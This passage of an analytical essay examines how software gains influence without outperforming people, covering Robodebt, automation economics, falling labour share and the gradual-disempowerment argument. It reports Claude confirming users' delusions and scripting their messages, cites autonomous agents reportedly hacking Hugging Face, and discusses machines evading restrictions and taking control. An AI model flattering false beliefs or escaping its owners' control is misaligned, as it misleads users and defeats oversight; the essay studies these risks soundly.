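The reply has some merit. Schneier lists many tasks that there are too few people to do, such as working out who is entitled to benefits or reporting on local council meetings. If no journalist attends a meeting, an imperfect automatic summary may be better than nothing. A system that gives equally good answers faster, as a calculator does, can also fairly be said to outperform people.

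Robodebt's answers were worse than caseworkers'. Its task was to find people who had been overpaid, and sending 20,000 letters a week is a poor measure of success if many of the letters are wrong. Working faster then only produces more mistakes. A careless caseworker making the same error might have harmed a few hundred people before someone noticed.

People probably could also have done the work. If a proper check took two hours, 20,000 cases a week would require about 1,000 full-time caseworkers, which is expensive but possible for a national government. When someone claims that people could not do a task at that scale, the reason is often that nobody wanted to pay enough people to do it.

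Scale also fails to explain why these particular systems became so widespread, because simpler alternatives could have handled just as many cases.

| System | Did it judge better than people? | Alternative |
|---|---|---|
| Ranked feeds | No human work to compare | A chronological list, which also works for any number of users |
| COMPAS | Barely or clearly better than untrained people, depending on the test | A formula with two facts |
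| Robodebt | No | Caseworkers who check payslips, at a higher cost |

Platforms prefer ranked feeds to chronological ones because ranked feeds keep users more active. Courts see every defendant in person anyway, so people could manage the number of cases that COMPAS handles. Only Robodebt's success depended mainly on cheaply doing work that would otherwise have taken many staff.

A more general problem is that the defence reduces the first premise to little more than the claim that people use computers for more and more tasks. Organisations rarely adopt a machine that has no advantage, so if being cheaper, faster or easier to apply to everyone counts as superiority, almost every computer system in use is superior, and its use is enough to prove it. The reduced premise is true, but it can't explain why people use computers, and no case could count against it. Even Robodebt, a clear counterexample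 under the narrow definition, would count as a success for the theory.

The wide definition is also less useful for predicting which systems will become influential. Someone looking for machines that beat people on accuracy tests would have noticed chess engines and storm models but missed Robodebt. To predict Robodebt, they would have had to ask who could save money with a cheap calculation and impose it on people who couldn't refuse.

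A better way to save the argument is to keep the narrow definition and accept that computers can also gain influence without outperforming people. Low cost, speed and scale can be enough, especially when the people who choose a system don't suffer from its mistakes. The conclusion that computers gain influence still holds, and is arguably stronger, because it no longer depends on machines improving. But it no longer follows from the premise that computers outperform people at more and more tasks, and forecasts of what machines will be able to do only partly predict how much influence they will have.

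### What early forecasters expected

Most early forecasters paid little attention to this second route. Simon and Newell, and later Moravec, predicted what machines would be able to do. The surveys of AI researchers were also about ability, so they could not show whether people would adopt a system long before it was good at its task.

Tomasik came closer in 2014, when he wrote that important trends in AI might involve "boring" business systems rather than the robots of films. He listed social networking, drones and smartphones among the most transformative computer technologies since 2000, and noted that AI was usually just one component of these products. That describes a social media feed well, because its ranking program is useful only if millions of people are already posting. Twitter, for example, did not introduce its ranking algorithm until 2016.

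But Tomasik was describing the previous 14 years, and he did not go on to ask whether mediocre software might gain power over people. In his next paragraph, he returned to intelligence and compared the rise of machines to one species outcompeting another.

Samuel Butler's 1863 argument from dependence fits these cases better in one respect, because people can come to depend on a machine that is useful but no better than they are. However, Butler wrote as though the people who chose the machines were the same people who became subservient to them. That was not true of Robodebt, which officials and ministers chose and which sent its letters to people on benefits.

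## How much economic weight the automated tasks carry

Machines can do most of the tasks in an industry and still account for little of a country's income. In farming, the standard example, tractors and combine harvesters took over most of the heavy work, food became cheap, and farming's share of national income has been falling towards zero. The number of tasks machines have taken over is therefore a poor guide to the economic weight of those tasks. That weight depends on how essential the remaining human work is to the economy, and on whether machines eventually take over that work too.

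### Tasks lost and tasks gained

Economists often study automation with a task-based model, in which producing anything means completing a list of tasks, and firms use either labour or capital, including machines and software, for each one. *Automation and New Tasks* (Acemoglu and Restrepo, 2019) describes two opposing effects. Automating a task displaces the people who did it and lowers labour's share of income, while new tasks that people do better, such as repairing the first computers, restore some of the demand for labour.

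Suppose an economy has 100 tasks that each account for 1 percent of its income, and people do 60 of them. Machines then take over 12, which leaves people with 48. If 12 new tasks appear and people do them all, they have 60 tasks again, but out of 112, so their share is only 54 percent. They need 30 new tasks to get back to 60 percent (78 out of 130).

New tasks have not always arrived fast enough to replace the work lost to automation. Acemoglu and Restrepo attribute the slower growth of American employment over three decades to weaker productivity growth, fewer new tasks for people, and faster displacement, especially in manufacturing. They assume in their model that people start with an advantage in new tasks. If a general AI system learned a new task as quickly as a person did, it could take over the task from the start, and the task would not increase demand for labour.

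### Ten tasks, nine of them automated

In the example above, each task's share of income stays fixed. In a real economy, the shares change as some tasks become cheap. The direction of the change depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily more of one task makes up for less of another. It is low for the tasks in a surgical operation, because extra sterilised instruments can't replace a missing surgeon. Different kinds of entertainment have a high elasticity, because someone who finds concerts expensive can watch films.

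Take ten tasks that people do, each with an output of 1. Machines then take over nine of them and raise their output to 100, while one person continues to do the tenth task at 1. Economists commonly combine the outputs, *x*, like this:

Total output = (*x*₁^ρ + *x*₂^ρ + … + *x*₁₀^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (elasticity − 1) ÷ elasticity

If the tasks are poor substitutes, with an elasticity of 0.5, then ρ is −1 and total output is the reciprocal of the sum of the reciprocals of the tasks' outputs. With ten tasks at an output of 1 each, the total is 1 ÷ 10 = 0.1. When automation raises nine of them to 100, the total rises to 1 ÷ (9/100 + 1) = 0.917, about 9.2 times as much. In a competitive market, each task's share of income is the reciprocal of its output divided by the sum of the reciprocals, so the human task's share is 1 ÷ 1.09, or 92 percent.

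If the tasks are good substitutes, with an elasticity of 2, ρ is ½. Total output rises from 10² = 100 to (9 × 10 + 1)² = 8,281, about 83 times as much. The human task's share of income is 1/91, or about 1 percent.

These results are calculated with fixed quantities, so they leave the people who lost the other nine tasks idle. If those people all moved to the last task and did it equally well, its output would rise to 10 and the shares would change.

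| | Poor substitutes (0.5) | Good substitutes (2) |
|---|---|---|
| Total output, compared with the start | 9.2 times | 83 times |
| Human share of income, one person working | 92% | 1.1% |
| Human share, all ten working on the last task | 53% | 3.4% |
| Human share, machines also doing the last task | 0.1% | 0.1% |

A small share can still mean a good income. With good substitutes and all ten people working on the last task, people earn only 3.4 percent of the total, but the total has grown so much that each earns almost three times as much as before. This assumes that everyone can move to the last task, which is optimistic, since a laid-off translator can't quickly become an electrician.

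In the last row, machines also raise output of the tenth task to 100, and one person still produces 1 of those 100 units. The task accounts for a tenth of all income and the person earns a hundredth of that, whichever elasticity applies. If machines can expand all ten tasks further at negligible cost, the human share of income falls towards zero. If the tasks are poor substitutes for each other, the person who earned 92 percent of income goes back to earning exactly what the task paid at the start.

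### Bottlenecks

The bottleneck argument is based on the poor-substitutes case. A bottleneck task is one that machines have not yet taken over and that limits the gains from automating the others. In the example, even if machines raised output on their nine tasks from 100 to a million, total output would rise only from 9.2 to 10 times its starting level.

Aghion, Jones and Jones (2017), in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, built this idea into a model of the whole economy. They started from the economist William Baumol's 1967 observation that industries with fast-growing productivity often shrink as a share of the economy, while slow-growing ones, such as many services, expand. In one of their simulations, machines take over a constant fraction of the remaining tasks each year, so automation approaches 100 percent without reaching it. Capital's share of income rises from zero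 to about one third and stays there, which leaves people with about two thirds of all income even as they do a fraction of the tasks that approaches zero.

This result depends on two effects offsetting each other. Each newly automated task adds to capital's share, but machines' output also becomes cheaper, which reduces what the automated tasks earn. Aghion and colleagues note that these effects stop balancing if automation is too fast compared with investment. Capital's share can then approach 100 percent even though people still do a few tasks. A sudden advance that automated many tasks at once would therefore threaten labour income more than the steady rate of takeover Hanson expected.

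In *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, Jones and Tonetti (2026) used American data to estimate what would have happened if machines had kept improving since 1950 but had taken over no new tasks. By their estimate, about 87 percent of the growth in private-sector productivity up to 2023 would have disappeared, because the tasks still done by humans would have limited total output. *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, a 2026 essay by the economist Charles Jones, uses the desktop computer as an example. It has 100 million times as many transistors as people had access to in the 1970s, but its owner is not 100 million times as productive.

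Jones and Tonetti project that annual economic growth will reach only 2.5 percent by 2075 if AI continues the historical pattern. If the whole economy instead automates as fast as the computer industry has, incomes in their model become infinite around 2060. Infinite incomes here mean that growth accelerates until the model breaks down, which happens only once machines have taken over the last bottlenecks.

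In an earlier version of the paper, Jones and Tonetti compared long-run paths for income. If people keep a small set of tasks forever, labour's share of income eventually rises to 100 percent, while on another path capital's share rises to 100 percent instead. They found that output per person was remarkably similar on these paths for the next 75 years. It might therefore be hard to tell from growth figures whether people will end up with nearly all of the income or almost none.

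Evidence from past technology favours poor substitution. Jones and Tonetti cite a 2025 estimate of 0.4 to 0.5 for the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour, close to the lower value in the example. Radiology also looks like a bottleneck, since radiologists' pay rose while software made part of their work cheaper. But an elasticity estimated from technologies such as tractors and spreadsheets may not apply to AI agents, and once machines can do every task cheaply, people are not protected whatever the elasticity is.

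### What people could still do

Even if machines were better at everything, people might keep some work because of comparative advantage, a preference for human work, or moral objections to using machines.

Whoever gives up the least by doing a task has a comparative advantage in it. Suppose a machine can write 100 reports or cook 20 meals in an hour, while a person can write one report or cook two meals. The machine is better at both, but it gives up five reports for every meal it cooks, while the person gives up only half a report. If machine time is scarce, it makes sense for the person to cook.

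Although comparative advantage guarantees that people have something useful to do, the work may not pay enough to live on. The two meals the person makes in an hour save six minutes of machine time. If machine time costs $1 an hour, nobody has a reason to pay the person more than 10 cents an hour.

Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, models an economy where computers can do all work, given enough computing power. Labour's share of income also approaches zero in this model as computing grows without limit. Wages never fall to zero, and on average they are higher than before such machines existed. But a wage can't exceed the cost of the computing that would replace the worker, so wages don't keep growing with total income.

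Restrepo also explains why people and machines don't specialise in different tasks, as two trading countries might. If people kept an essential task to themselves, its output would stay fixed while machines expanded everything else, so it would soon become worthwhile to use machines for that task too. People remain the only ones doing a task only if the economy can grow without it. Restrepo suggests arts and crafts, hospitality and judicial work as possible examples.

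How long this would take is very uncertain. Restrepo puts the world's current computing capacity at about 10²¹ operations a second and a human brain's at 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁸. Even at the lowest figure, 8 billion brains would have about 8,000 times the capacity of all existing computers. But replacing someone's work may take far less computing than their brain performs, just as a phone can beat any human chess player with less capacity than a brain.

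The second reason, a preference for human work, already protects professional chess. Some people will also pay more for a hand-thrown bowl or a live singer because a person made the effort. Others want a nurse who can share their feelings as well as recognise them. But a patient who would choose a human doctor over an equally good machine might choose the machine if it were much more likely to find a cancer. Tastes can also change, and children who grow up with machine tutors may see nothing special in a human one.

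The moral reason is that a person should make some decisions, such as whether to send someone to prison or fire a weapon. If the reason is that human judges make fewer mistakes or explain themselves better, it fails once machines do both better. It is more likely to last if people believe that only a human being should judge another, or that someone must be answerable for the decision. Even then, a society that saw machines make far fairer decisions might reconsider. A law that requires a human judge also protects the judge's job more reliably than it keeps the decision human, because the judge can simply sign what the software recommends.

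### Young workers in exposed jobs

Current machines are far from doing everything, so the data can test only the early stages of these models. The most detailed American study, *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026), followed 3.5 to 5 million workers a month through payroll records from ADP. It ranked occupations by how many of their tasks AI could affect and divided them into five groups.

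From November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, to June 2026, employment of workers aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11 percent in the two most exposed groups of jobs and grew by about 10 percent in the other three. Young workers' employment in the exposed jobs was therefore 19 percent lower than if it had grown as fast as in the other groups (0.89 ÷ 1.10 = 0.81). Experienced workers had no comparable gap. Total employment in the sample rose by about 6 percent, and by 4 percent even in the most exposed group.

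Firms mostly hired fewer young people rather than dismissing more. The losses were concentrated in occupations where people used AI to do the work for them. Where people used it as an aid, employment was flat or rising, especially among older workers. The bottleneck argument would roughly lead us to expect this if AI can do a junior employee's routine work but can't replace a senior employee's judgement, since firms would then have less use for junior employees and at least as much use for senior ones.

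Brynjolfsson and colleagues describe the gap as an early warning and don't claim that AI caused it. Exposed and less exposed occupations had already followed different paths before ChatGPT, particularly during the pandemic. Differences in education complicate the comparison even more. In firms with records back to 2018, young workers' employment grew by 18 percentage points less in the most exposed group than in the least exposed. Adjusting for the share of graduates in each occupation halves the difference to 9 points and makes the evidence for it much weaker. A poor job market for graduates could explain this, but so could AI, which is good at what people learn from textbooks. The gap is also smaller in national surveys than in the ADP data.

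Iscenko and Millet (2026) reject the claim that AI is causing young workers' difficulties. Adjusting for rising interest rates, one rival explanation for weak hiring, barely changes the result in the payroll data, and the gap kept widening long after rates peaked. A policy brief from SIEPR, Stanford's institute for economic policy research, mentions other studies that found similar effects in the United States and Britain, beginning in 2022. That is early for AI to be the cause, because ChatGPT was available for only the last month of that year and firms would have needed time to adapt.

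Results from other countries are mixed. The Banque de France reported in October 2026 that permanent hiring of young people had fallen more in AI-exposed occupations since late 2022, but it found no discernible fall in the total number of workers. The French pattern resembles the American one, but it could partly reflect employers' caution about permanent contracts. Statistics Canada found no broad evidence that AI had substantially reduced hiring. Canadian employers had also hired fewer young people for jobs with little exposure to AI, which suggests a weak job market for beginners in general.

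### Low unemployment with little hiring

American unemployment was 4.0 percent in November 2026, so AI had not put a large part of the workforce out of work. New claims for unemployment benefits were at a 57-year low, according to Khaleej Times' *US economy roars ahead in third quarter, inflation remains high in October* (2026).

Low unemployment is weaker evidence against displacement than it seems. Someone who stops looking for work no longer counts as unemployed. Unemployment benefit claims mainly track layoffs, but the change among young workers was in hiring, and a graduate who never finds a first job usually can't claim benefits. UA.News' *Labor’s share of US economic output falls to record 52.8%* reports that employers added only 584,000 jobs in 2025, compared with 2 million in 2024.

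UA.News cites an estimate that the number of foreign-born workers has fallen by 1.1 to 1.4 million since January 2025, which its source links to stricter immigration policy. With fewer people looking for work, unemployment can stay low even if firms create few jobs. Investment related to AI also helped the economy grow at an annual rate of 4.3 percent in the third quarter of 2026. The AI boom supports employment for now because building and equipping data centres requires workers. That work could shrink once construction is finished, even if the computers in the data centres keep taking over tasks.

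### The fall in workers' share of income

International Business Times' *Workers Are Getting Their Smallest Share of America's Growing Economy* (2026) reports that in the third quarter of 2026, employees' pay and benefits made up 49.6 percent of American gross domestic income, which is all the income that production in the country generates. If the share stays below half, 2026 will be the first year below that level since 1929, when it was 49.5 percent, according to the official series in FRED's *Shares of gross domestic income*.

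AI is unlikely to be the main cause, because workers' share of income peaked at about 58 percent in 1970 and its decline sped up in the 2000s, well before language models. Hindustan Times' *Who Is—and Who Isn’t—Getting the Biggest Piece of the Booming Economy* lists the usual explanations: cheaper computing, imports from countries such as China, a few very productive firms that took over their markets, and weaker unions. Cheaper computing supports the broader claim that automation moves income away from labour, but nobody has cleanly separated its effect from the others.

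DiSalvo and York calculate in *Capital Is Not Taking Half of America's Income* that capital receives only 17 to 24 percent of gross income, although many commentators assume it receives everything labour doesn't. They also calculate that labour's share is higher and steadier than the Bureau of Labor Statistics' series suggests. The Bureau's *Labor share at its lowest level, 52.8 percent, in second quarter 2026* uses a different measure.

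Housing is one reason for the difference. National accounts credit homeowners with the rent they would earn if they let their homes. ITIF, a technology policy think tank, points out that rental income rose by 92 percent between early 2015 and early 2026, while wages and salaries rose by 68 percent. When rental income rises faster than pay, workers' share of income can fall even without automation.

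The rise in profits is harder to dismiss. Domestic corporate profits before tax reached a record 13.2 percent of domestic income in the third quarter of 2026, according to Hindustan Times, compared with an average of 9 percent in the year before the pandemic. AI has probably contributed, but partly through chip sales rather than the automation described in the task-based model. Nvidia earns enormous profits by selling chips to companies building data centres, and would earn them during the boom even if the chips never replaced a worker. Competition could reduce those profits later. Evidence of lasting automation should appear in firms that use AI to produce more with fewer people.

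A falling labour share can't settle the argument about substitution either. In the simulation by Aghion and colleagues, labour's share falls for a long time before it levels off at about two thirds. For decades, an economy whose labour share will eventually stabilise could look the same as one whose labour share is heading to zero.

### Why income is a rough guide to influence

In the example with ten tasks, when the tasks are poor substitutes for one another, the nine machine tasks together account for only 8 percent of income, or less than 1 percent each, but total output would fall to zero if any one of them stopped completely. Similarly, a country that spends very little on farming still can't go without food. In the formula for influence, *w* stands for how much of daily life depends on a task, so using the task's share of income instead would badly underestimate *w* for cheap, essential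 tasks.

Some influential systems hardly appear in income statistics. A social media feed charges its readers nothing, and Robodebt's averaging was cheap, which was much of its appeal. Income statistics also don't record who makes the decisions. A warehouse worker's wage counts as labour income even if software chooses every parcel, route and break.

Capital income is a poor measure of machines' influence because it goes to their owners, such as the hypothetical data centre owner in Fortune (2026) who is "just passively collecting checks". That owner would receive the same income whether they controlled the machines closely or decided very little about what the machines do. People who lose their earnings may also lose bargaining power and political weight, but how much they lose depends on institutions as well as markets.

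## Whether power passes from people to machines

People who lose their earnings still have votes, legal rights and the ability to protest. The strong form of the trajectory argument, in which machines come to make most important decisions, holds only if those protections weaken too. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in detail that these protections could weaken. They conclude that people could permanently lose control of the economy, culture and the state even if AI improves only in small steps and no machine ever tries to seize power.

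### Why institutions serve people

AI researchers use "alignment" to mean how well an AI system does what people want. Kulveit and colleagues apply the word to institutions as well. Their reasoning has six steps:

1. Large systems such as the economy and the state now produce roughly what people want, though nothing guarantees that they will.
2. They do so partly because people steer them deliberately, and partly because they cannot run without human work and thought.
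3. If AI replaces that work and thought, both kinds of control weaken.
4. Where a system already rewards outcomes that are bad for people, AI may pursue those rewards more effectively than people do.
5. The systems affect one another, so trouble in one makes the others worse.
6. If they all drift away from what people want, people lose the power to command resources or influence outcomes, and perhaps even to feed themselves.

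Most of the argument depends on the idea that institutions need people. People deliberately influence governments and companies by voting, striking and boycotting. They also have influence because a government needs them to pay taxes, serve in the army and staff its offices, so even a dictator has to keep many of them reasonably content. Kulveit and colleagues think this dependence is easy to overlook because no society has ever been without it.

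Suppose a government collects $100 billion a year, $80 billion of it from taxes on wages. If half of all workers strike for a month, the government loses about $3.3 billion in revenue. If AI companies later pay most of the tax and wages supply only $10 billion, the same strike costs it about $0.4 billion. The government then has much less reason to give in, even though workers have the same right to strike.

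### The economy, culture and the state

Consumer spending makes up about 70 percent of American output, and most consumers have money because they work. If AI does the work instead, the money goes elsewhere, and firms have less reason to make what ordinary people want. In what Kulveit and colleagues call "relative disempowerment", people stay well off but make a shrinking share of economic decisions. In the more extreme "absolute disempowerment", AI-run businesses outbid people for land, energy and raw materials, and people struggle to afford necessities while the economy grows.

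Competition would push firms in this direction. A firm can copy a trained AI system far more cheaply than it can train another employee, and most rules and taxes on employees don't apply to software. The process can also begin before machines can do the work, because people stop training for jobs they expect to disappear and so become easier to replace. The fall in American computer science enrolment may be an early example, although nobody has shown that fear of AI caused most of it.

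Kulveit and colleagues describe culture as ideas, customs and works of art that compete to spread from person to person. An idea that ruins the people who hold it has usually spread less far, because their communities fail. AI systems can now write, recommend and summarise, so an idea could eventually spread without healthy human communities. The paper's early example is "Sydney", a moody and sometimes hostile personality that appeared in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in 2023. Users posted their conversations with it, newspapers wrote about it, and the text became training data. Other companies' models could later imitate it after a few lines of prompting. The harm was small and people did most of the spreading, so this is weak evidence that culture can spread without them.

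The state depends on people for taxes, for soldiers and police who can refuse an order, and for officials who apply the law with discretion. Automation could reduce all three kinds of dependence. Elections might continue, but politicians would rely on AI to advise them, draft laws and even explain what the law is.

The closest precedent that Kulveit and colleagues offer is the "rentier state", which lives on income such as oil revenue and depends less on its citizens. The precedent is imperfect, since Norway earns a great deal from oil and has remained a democracy, perhaps because its democratic institutions were already strong when it found the oil. Pensioners also keep considerable political power in many countries long after they stop working. But Norway still needs its workers, and pensioners vote alongside workers whose cooperation the government needs, so neither case shows what would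 happen to a population that no institution needed.

### Why one domain may not protect another

Kulveit and colleagues argue that using whichever institution still works to correct the others would shift the problem from one institution to another. If a government taxed AI companies and paid everyone an income, for example, people would no longer fall into poverty, but they would depend on a government that no longer needed their taxes. If it became less responsive to them, they would have little to bargain with.

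Companies can also use their wealth to change the rules, as the tobacco industry did for decades through lobbying and advertising. An AI company that profits from replacing workers has a reason to oppose laws that protect them, and each success gives it more money for the next campaign.

The paper suggests requiring human oversight of critical decisions, taxing AI revenue, and building AI delegates that represent people's interests at machine speed. Such restrictions cost money, so firms have a reason to evade them, and a country that adopts them alone may fall behind its rivals. Kulveit and colleagues write that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping the process, though they think people can still intervene.

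In this argument, the influence of one system on another doesn't depend on human values, so it can spread corrections as well as damage. The conclusion that things will get worse therefore depends on a further claim, that the incentives to replace people are stronger than the incentives to protect them. That claim is plausible for firms in competitive markets but much less certain for voters, courts and governments.

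### Tomasik's route through trade

Tomasik had described a simpler route to political power. He expected that machines might first become valuable trading partners and then put people out of business by producing more. They would gain political clout as their wealth grew, and soon control the world. He drew on the writer J. Storrs Hall's point that an AI system would find it very hard to outgrow the whole world economy by itself. It would do better to specialise and sell its services, as ambitious people do.

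Tomasik's precedents had very different outcomes. Internet Explorer displaced Netscape, and web users changed browsers. Europeans displaced Native Americans, with terrible results. The United States gained enormous influence over other countries after the Second World War, but those countries survived and many prospered. Even if machines became far more productive than people, we could not tell from these examples which outcome to expect.

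Tomasik also compared AI to corporations and to the world economy, which can move in directions that no individual chose. The blogger Scott Alexander objected that such groups are not superintelligent, since no team of ordinary eight-year-olds, however large, could beat a chess grandmaster. Tomasik answered that companies improve over time because the better-organised ones survive. The objection matters less for political power, because a company can lobby successfully without being superintelligent.

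Tomasik was writing about "rogue" AI, machines that pursue their own goals and use their wealth to advance them. Such machines would have to hold property or work through people who do. Kulveit and colleagues don't need to assume any of this, because in their account people can lose bargaining power even if every machine obeys its owner. Their account is therefore closer to the trajectory argument and to Butler's idea of dependence that nobody planned.

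### People already own better software

AI Impacts records an objection to this argument. People own a lot of software that does its task far better than they can, and it does not generally disempower them, even when it makes many "decisions" while carrying out their wishes. A spreadsheet, for example, gives an accountant more power.

Kulveit and colleagues could answer that earlier machines automated only narrow tasks. A calculator does arithmetic, but a person still has to decide what to calculate and what the answer means. AI can increasingly do those parts as well. If it comes to do all of them, the accountant's experience with spreadsheets is a poor guide. This would explain why the future might differ from the past, but Kulveit and colleagues would be conceding that the past record favours the objection.

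The objection also applies only to people who own the software. The Australians who received Robodebt letters did not own the system that sent them, and a job applicant does not own the program that rejects her. Both can lose control over part of their lives to software. But the people who chose the software have gained the control that the others lost, so in these cases power moves from some people to others.

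### Whether skill wins over long periods

The computer scientists Barak and Edelman, in *AI will change the world, but won't take it over*, accept that AI will surpass people in many technical and creative fields but doubt that this will make machines the leaders of companies and countries. People can test an engineer's or programmer's work soon after it is finished, but a chief executive follows a strategy for years before anyone can tell whether it was good. Over such periods, chance and other people's reactions limit what even a brilliant planner can foresee.

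Suppose the error in a business forecast doubles every three months. A forecaster whose initial error is ten times smaller can then see about ten months further ahead, because an error takes about 3.3 doublings to grow tenfold. An initial error a hundred times smaller extends the forecast by only about 20 months in total. Storm forecasting fits this pattern, since DeepMind's model was a large advance but gained about one day.

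Barak and Edelman also compare Swedish men's scores on tests for military service. Doctors scored about 1.2 standard deviations above average, the heads of companies with at least 250 employees about 0.85, and mayors about 0.6. If quick reasoning were the key to leadership, they argue, leaders would come from the top 0.1 percent. The data are only suggestive, because they cover differences between people, and a machine could be much further from the average than any of these men.

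Barak and Edelman are more persuasive when they compare a firm whose human chief executive has AI engineers and advisers with one run entirely by AI. The first firm can use nearly all the same abilities, so the second would have to gain a great deal from machine strategy alone to do better. They also doubt that a company's board would follow a plan whose reasons nobody could explain.

One reader of the essay objected that a machine needs only a single long-term strategy that people cannot match. Another denied that scientists and engineers have short-term goals, citing Richard Hamilton's plan for proving the original Poincaré conjecture, which was only an outline until Grigori Perelman completed it. The evidence from 2026 does not decide the matter, because it covers much shorter periods than the years a strategy for a company or a country takes. AI systems matched leading forecasters on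 questions that resolved within months, and the research tasks OpenAI measured would take a person two to four hours.

Even if Barak and Edelman are right, they answer only part of the case for gradual disempowerment. A firm whose chief executive is human and whose engineers are AIs employs very few people. If most firms looked like that, human leaders would run the economy, but nearly everyone else would lose the bargaining power that comes from work.

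### Slow diffusion and human control

In their 2025 essay "AI as Normal Technology", the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect AI to resemble electricity or the internet. They distinguish between inventing a method, turning it into useful products, and adopting those products. Adoption is slow because organisations have to change how they work. Factory owners took decades to benefit fully from electric motors because they first had to redesign their buildings around them.

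Narayanan and Kapoor also distinguish ability from power. A very capable system has only the access and authority that people give it. The two expect more and more human work to consist of specifying, monitoring and checking what AI does. People would keep control much as they do with other complex technology, through audits, safety rules and the ability to switch systems off.

Clinical psychologists ignored accurate formulas for decades, while hurricane forecasters adopted AI within two seasons. Slow adoption does not rule out gradual disempowerment, which need not happen by any particular date. Its main benefit is that a legislature with thirty years to respond can correct mistakes that it could not correct in three.

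Narayanan and Kapoor's expectation about human control depends on whether people actually check the work of machines, for example when a radiologist signs a report that software drafted. They also predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting events such as elections. That prediction still held in mid-2026, but only narrowly.

### Conflict and resistance

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, criticises gradual scenarios on sociological grounds. He argues that Kulveit and colleagues, like Kasirzadeh, include only feedback that makes the danger worse. In their scenarios, he says, societies slide towards catastrophe without serious opposition, as though technology developed by its own logic and people merely adjusted. He borrows a metaphor from Roland's history of military technology, in which an invention opens a door but people decide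 whether to walk through it.

People also react to what they expect, whether or not they are right. If enough customers believe a bank will fail, they withdraw their money and it does fail. Similarly, a widespread belief that AI is about to take control could lead to strikes, bans or political conflict long before any machine could take control. Jedlička calls this kind of abrupt social change, provoked by the approach of advanced AI, a "social singularity".

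Some of the evidence supports him. Medicare's payment rules keep physicians in charge of reading scans. Australian courts and a royal commission condemned Robodebt, though only after it had run for more than four years. In both cases institutions pushed back, which is the kind of feedback he thinks the scenarios lack.

Kulveit and colleagues partly account for resistance, since they expect firms and governments that refuse to replace people to lose to those that replace them. Jedlička's criticism is strongest where that competition is weak, such as within a single country's courts or welfare office. Conflict could also speed up the handover, because a government that feared a rival might automate its army sooner. His argument gives good reason to doubt that disempowerment would be smooth, but it doesn't show that the outcome would be safer.

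### Machines, owners or nobody

In *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, the economist Carvalho (2025) complains that fears of malicious superintelligence have overshadowed AI's political and economic risks. If a few owners gain power through obedient machines, people can respond with taxes, competition law or public ownership, but these wouldn't help much against machines that no longer obeyed anyone.

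A third possibility is that nobody has the power to change course. Suppose every airline lets software set its prices, and any airline that stops loses money. The software follows its owners' instructions, but no owner can afford to change them. Much of what Kulveit and colleagues describe fits this pattern, since they think the process could come from individuals and institutions following their own local incentives.

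Counting automated decisions would not distinguish these possibilities. Attempts to change the system would be more informative.

| What someone tries | If owners have the power | If competition has removed it | If machines have power of their own |
|---|---|---|---|
| One owner changes the instructions | The system changes at little cost | The system changes, but the owner loses business | The system does not change as intended |
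| A new owner has different aims | The system follows the new aims | The new owner soon copies the old policy | The system keeps its old aims |
| A government restricts all firms equally | Owners comply or lobby against it | Firms comply easily, since no rival gains | The systems evade the restriction |

By these tests, the influential systems of the past served the people who ran them. A platform can reorder a feed by changing a few weights, and the government was able to stop Robodebt. The wholesalers who need forecasting software to match their rivals' prices are closer to the case in which competition leaves no choice.

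Evidence of machines acting outside their owners' control is newer. The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to 'surrender' free will to AI* mentions that in the summer of 2026, autonomous agents developed by OpenAI hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. It lists the hack among the incidents that raised fears of AI slipping out of human control. A break-in is serious, but machines would have power over a society only if they could keep what they took after people tried to take it back.

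Kulveit and colleagues propose tracking how many major corporate decisions AI makes, how much money it spends without supervision, how much popular culture it produces and how complicated laws become. These figures would show how far the handover had gone, but not who could reverse it or whether they would want to.

Owners of capital may also lose power. Kulveit and colleagues cite Millidge's argument that owning capital does not protect anyone's power during very rapid growth. The English landed aristocracy began the Industrial Revolution in a strong position but lost power to entrepreneurs. If AI companies grew much faster than the rest of the economy, today's shareholders in other industries could lose power in a similar way.

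### Disempowerment in conversations with Claude

Nobody has measured human control over whole societies, but in *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for a smaller version of the problem in 1.5 million consumer conversations with the chatbot Claude from 12 to 19 December 2025. They describe a person as "situationally disempowered" to the extent that they have false beliefs about reality, make value judgements that are not truly their own, or act against their own values.

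Under this definition, someone who forgets how to navigate by the stars because they have GPS is not disempowered, and neither is a patient who sensibly defers to a doctor. But a person who values a forest and lets an AI write a public comment that fails to defend it is disempowered, even if they are able to write their own.

A transcript rarely shows what a person's values are, so Sharma and colleagues mostly measured the potential for disempowerment. One Claude model removed conversations that were clearly irrelevant, such as purely technical ones, and a stronger one rated the potential in the rest from none to severe. In conversations rated moderate or severe, they also looked for signs that harm had happened, such as the user regretting a message they had sent.

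| Kind of distortion | A severe case | Share with severe potential | Share with signs that it happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beliefs about reality | The AI confirms a delusion | 0.076% | 0.048% |
| Value judgements | The user routinely leaves moral judgements to the AI | 0.01% to 0.076% | None found |
| Actions | The user leaves many decisions to the AI | 0.01% to 0.076% | 0.018% |

These rates are low, but chatbots have a great many users. At 100 million conversations a day, 0.076 percent would be 76,000. The problem was also more common in conversations about personal matters. About 8 percent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential of some kind, compared with less than 1 percent of those about software development, which made up about 40 percent of all use.

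In the worst cases, Claude told users that they were right about elaborate plots against them. Usually the user proposed the false belief, Claude agreed enthusiastically, and the user built on the answer. Other users asked for the exact words to send to a partner, sent them, and came back upset. Some wrote that the message "wasn't me".

Rare events are hard to count accurately. Sharma and colleagues report that more than 95 percent of the model's ratings were within one level of a human's, but the scale has only four levels, and the model could rate a moderate case as severe and still be within one level. If it wrongly rated one harmless conversation in 2,000 as severe, those mistakes would produce a rate of 0.05 percent, about two-thirds of the highest figure in the table. The count probably also misses some real cases, because users who regret following advice may never return to say so,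 and some never realise they were misled.

All four researchers had ties to the product or the theory. Sharma and McCain worked at Anthropic, which makes Claude, when they wrote the paper, and Raymond Douglas and David Duvenaud also co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment*. Still, Anthropic had little commercial reason to publish some of the results. In ratings that users submitted from late 2024 to late 2025, conversations with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment became more common, particularly after May 2025. A change in who submits ratings could explain the rise.

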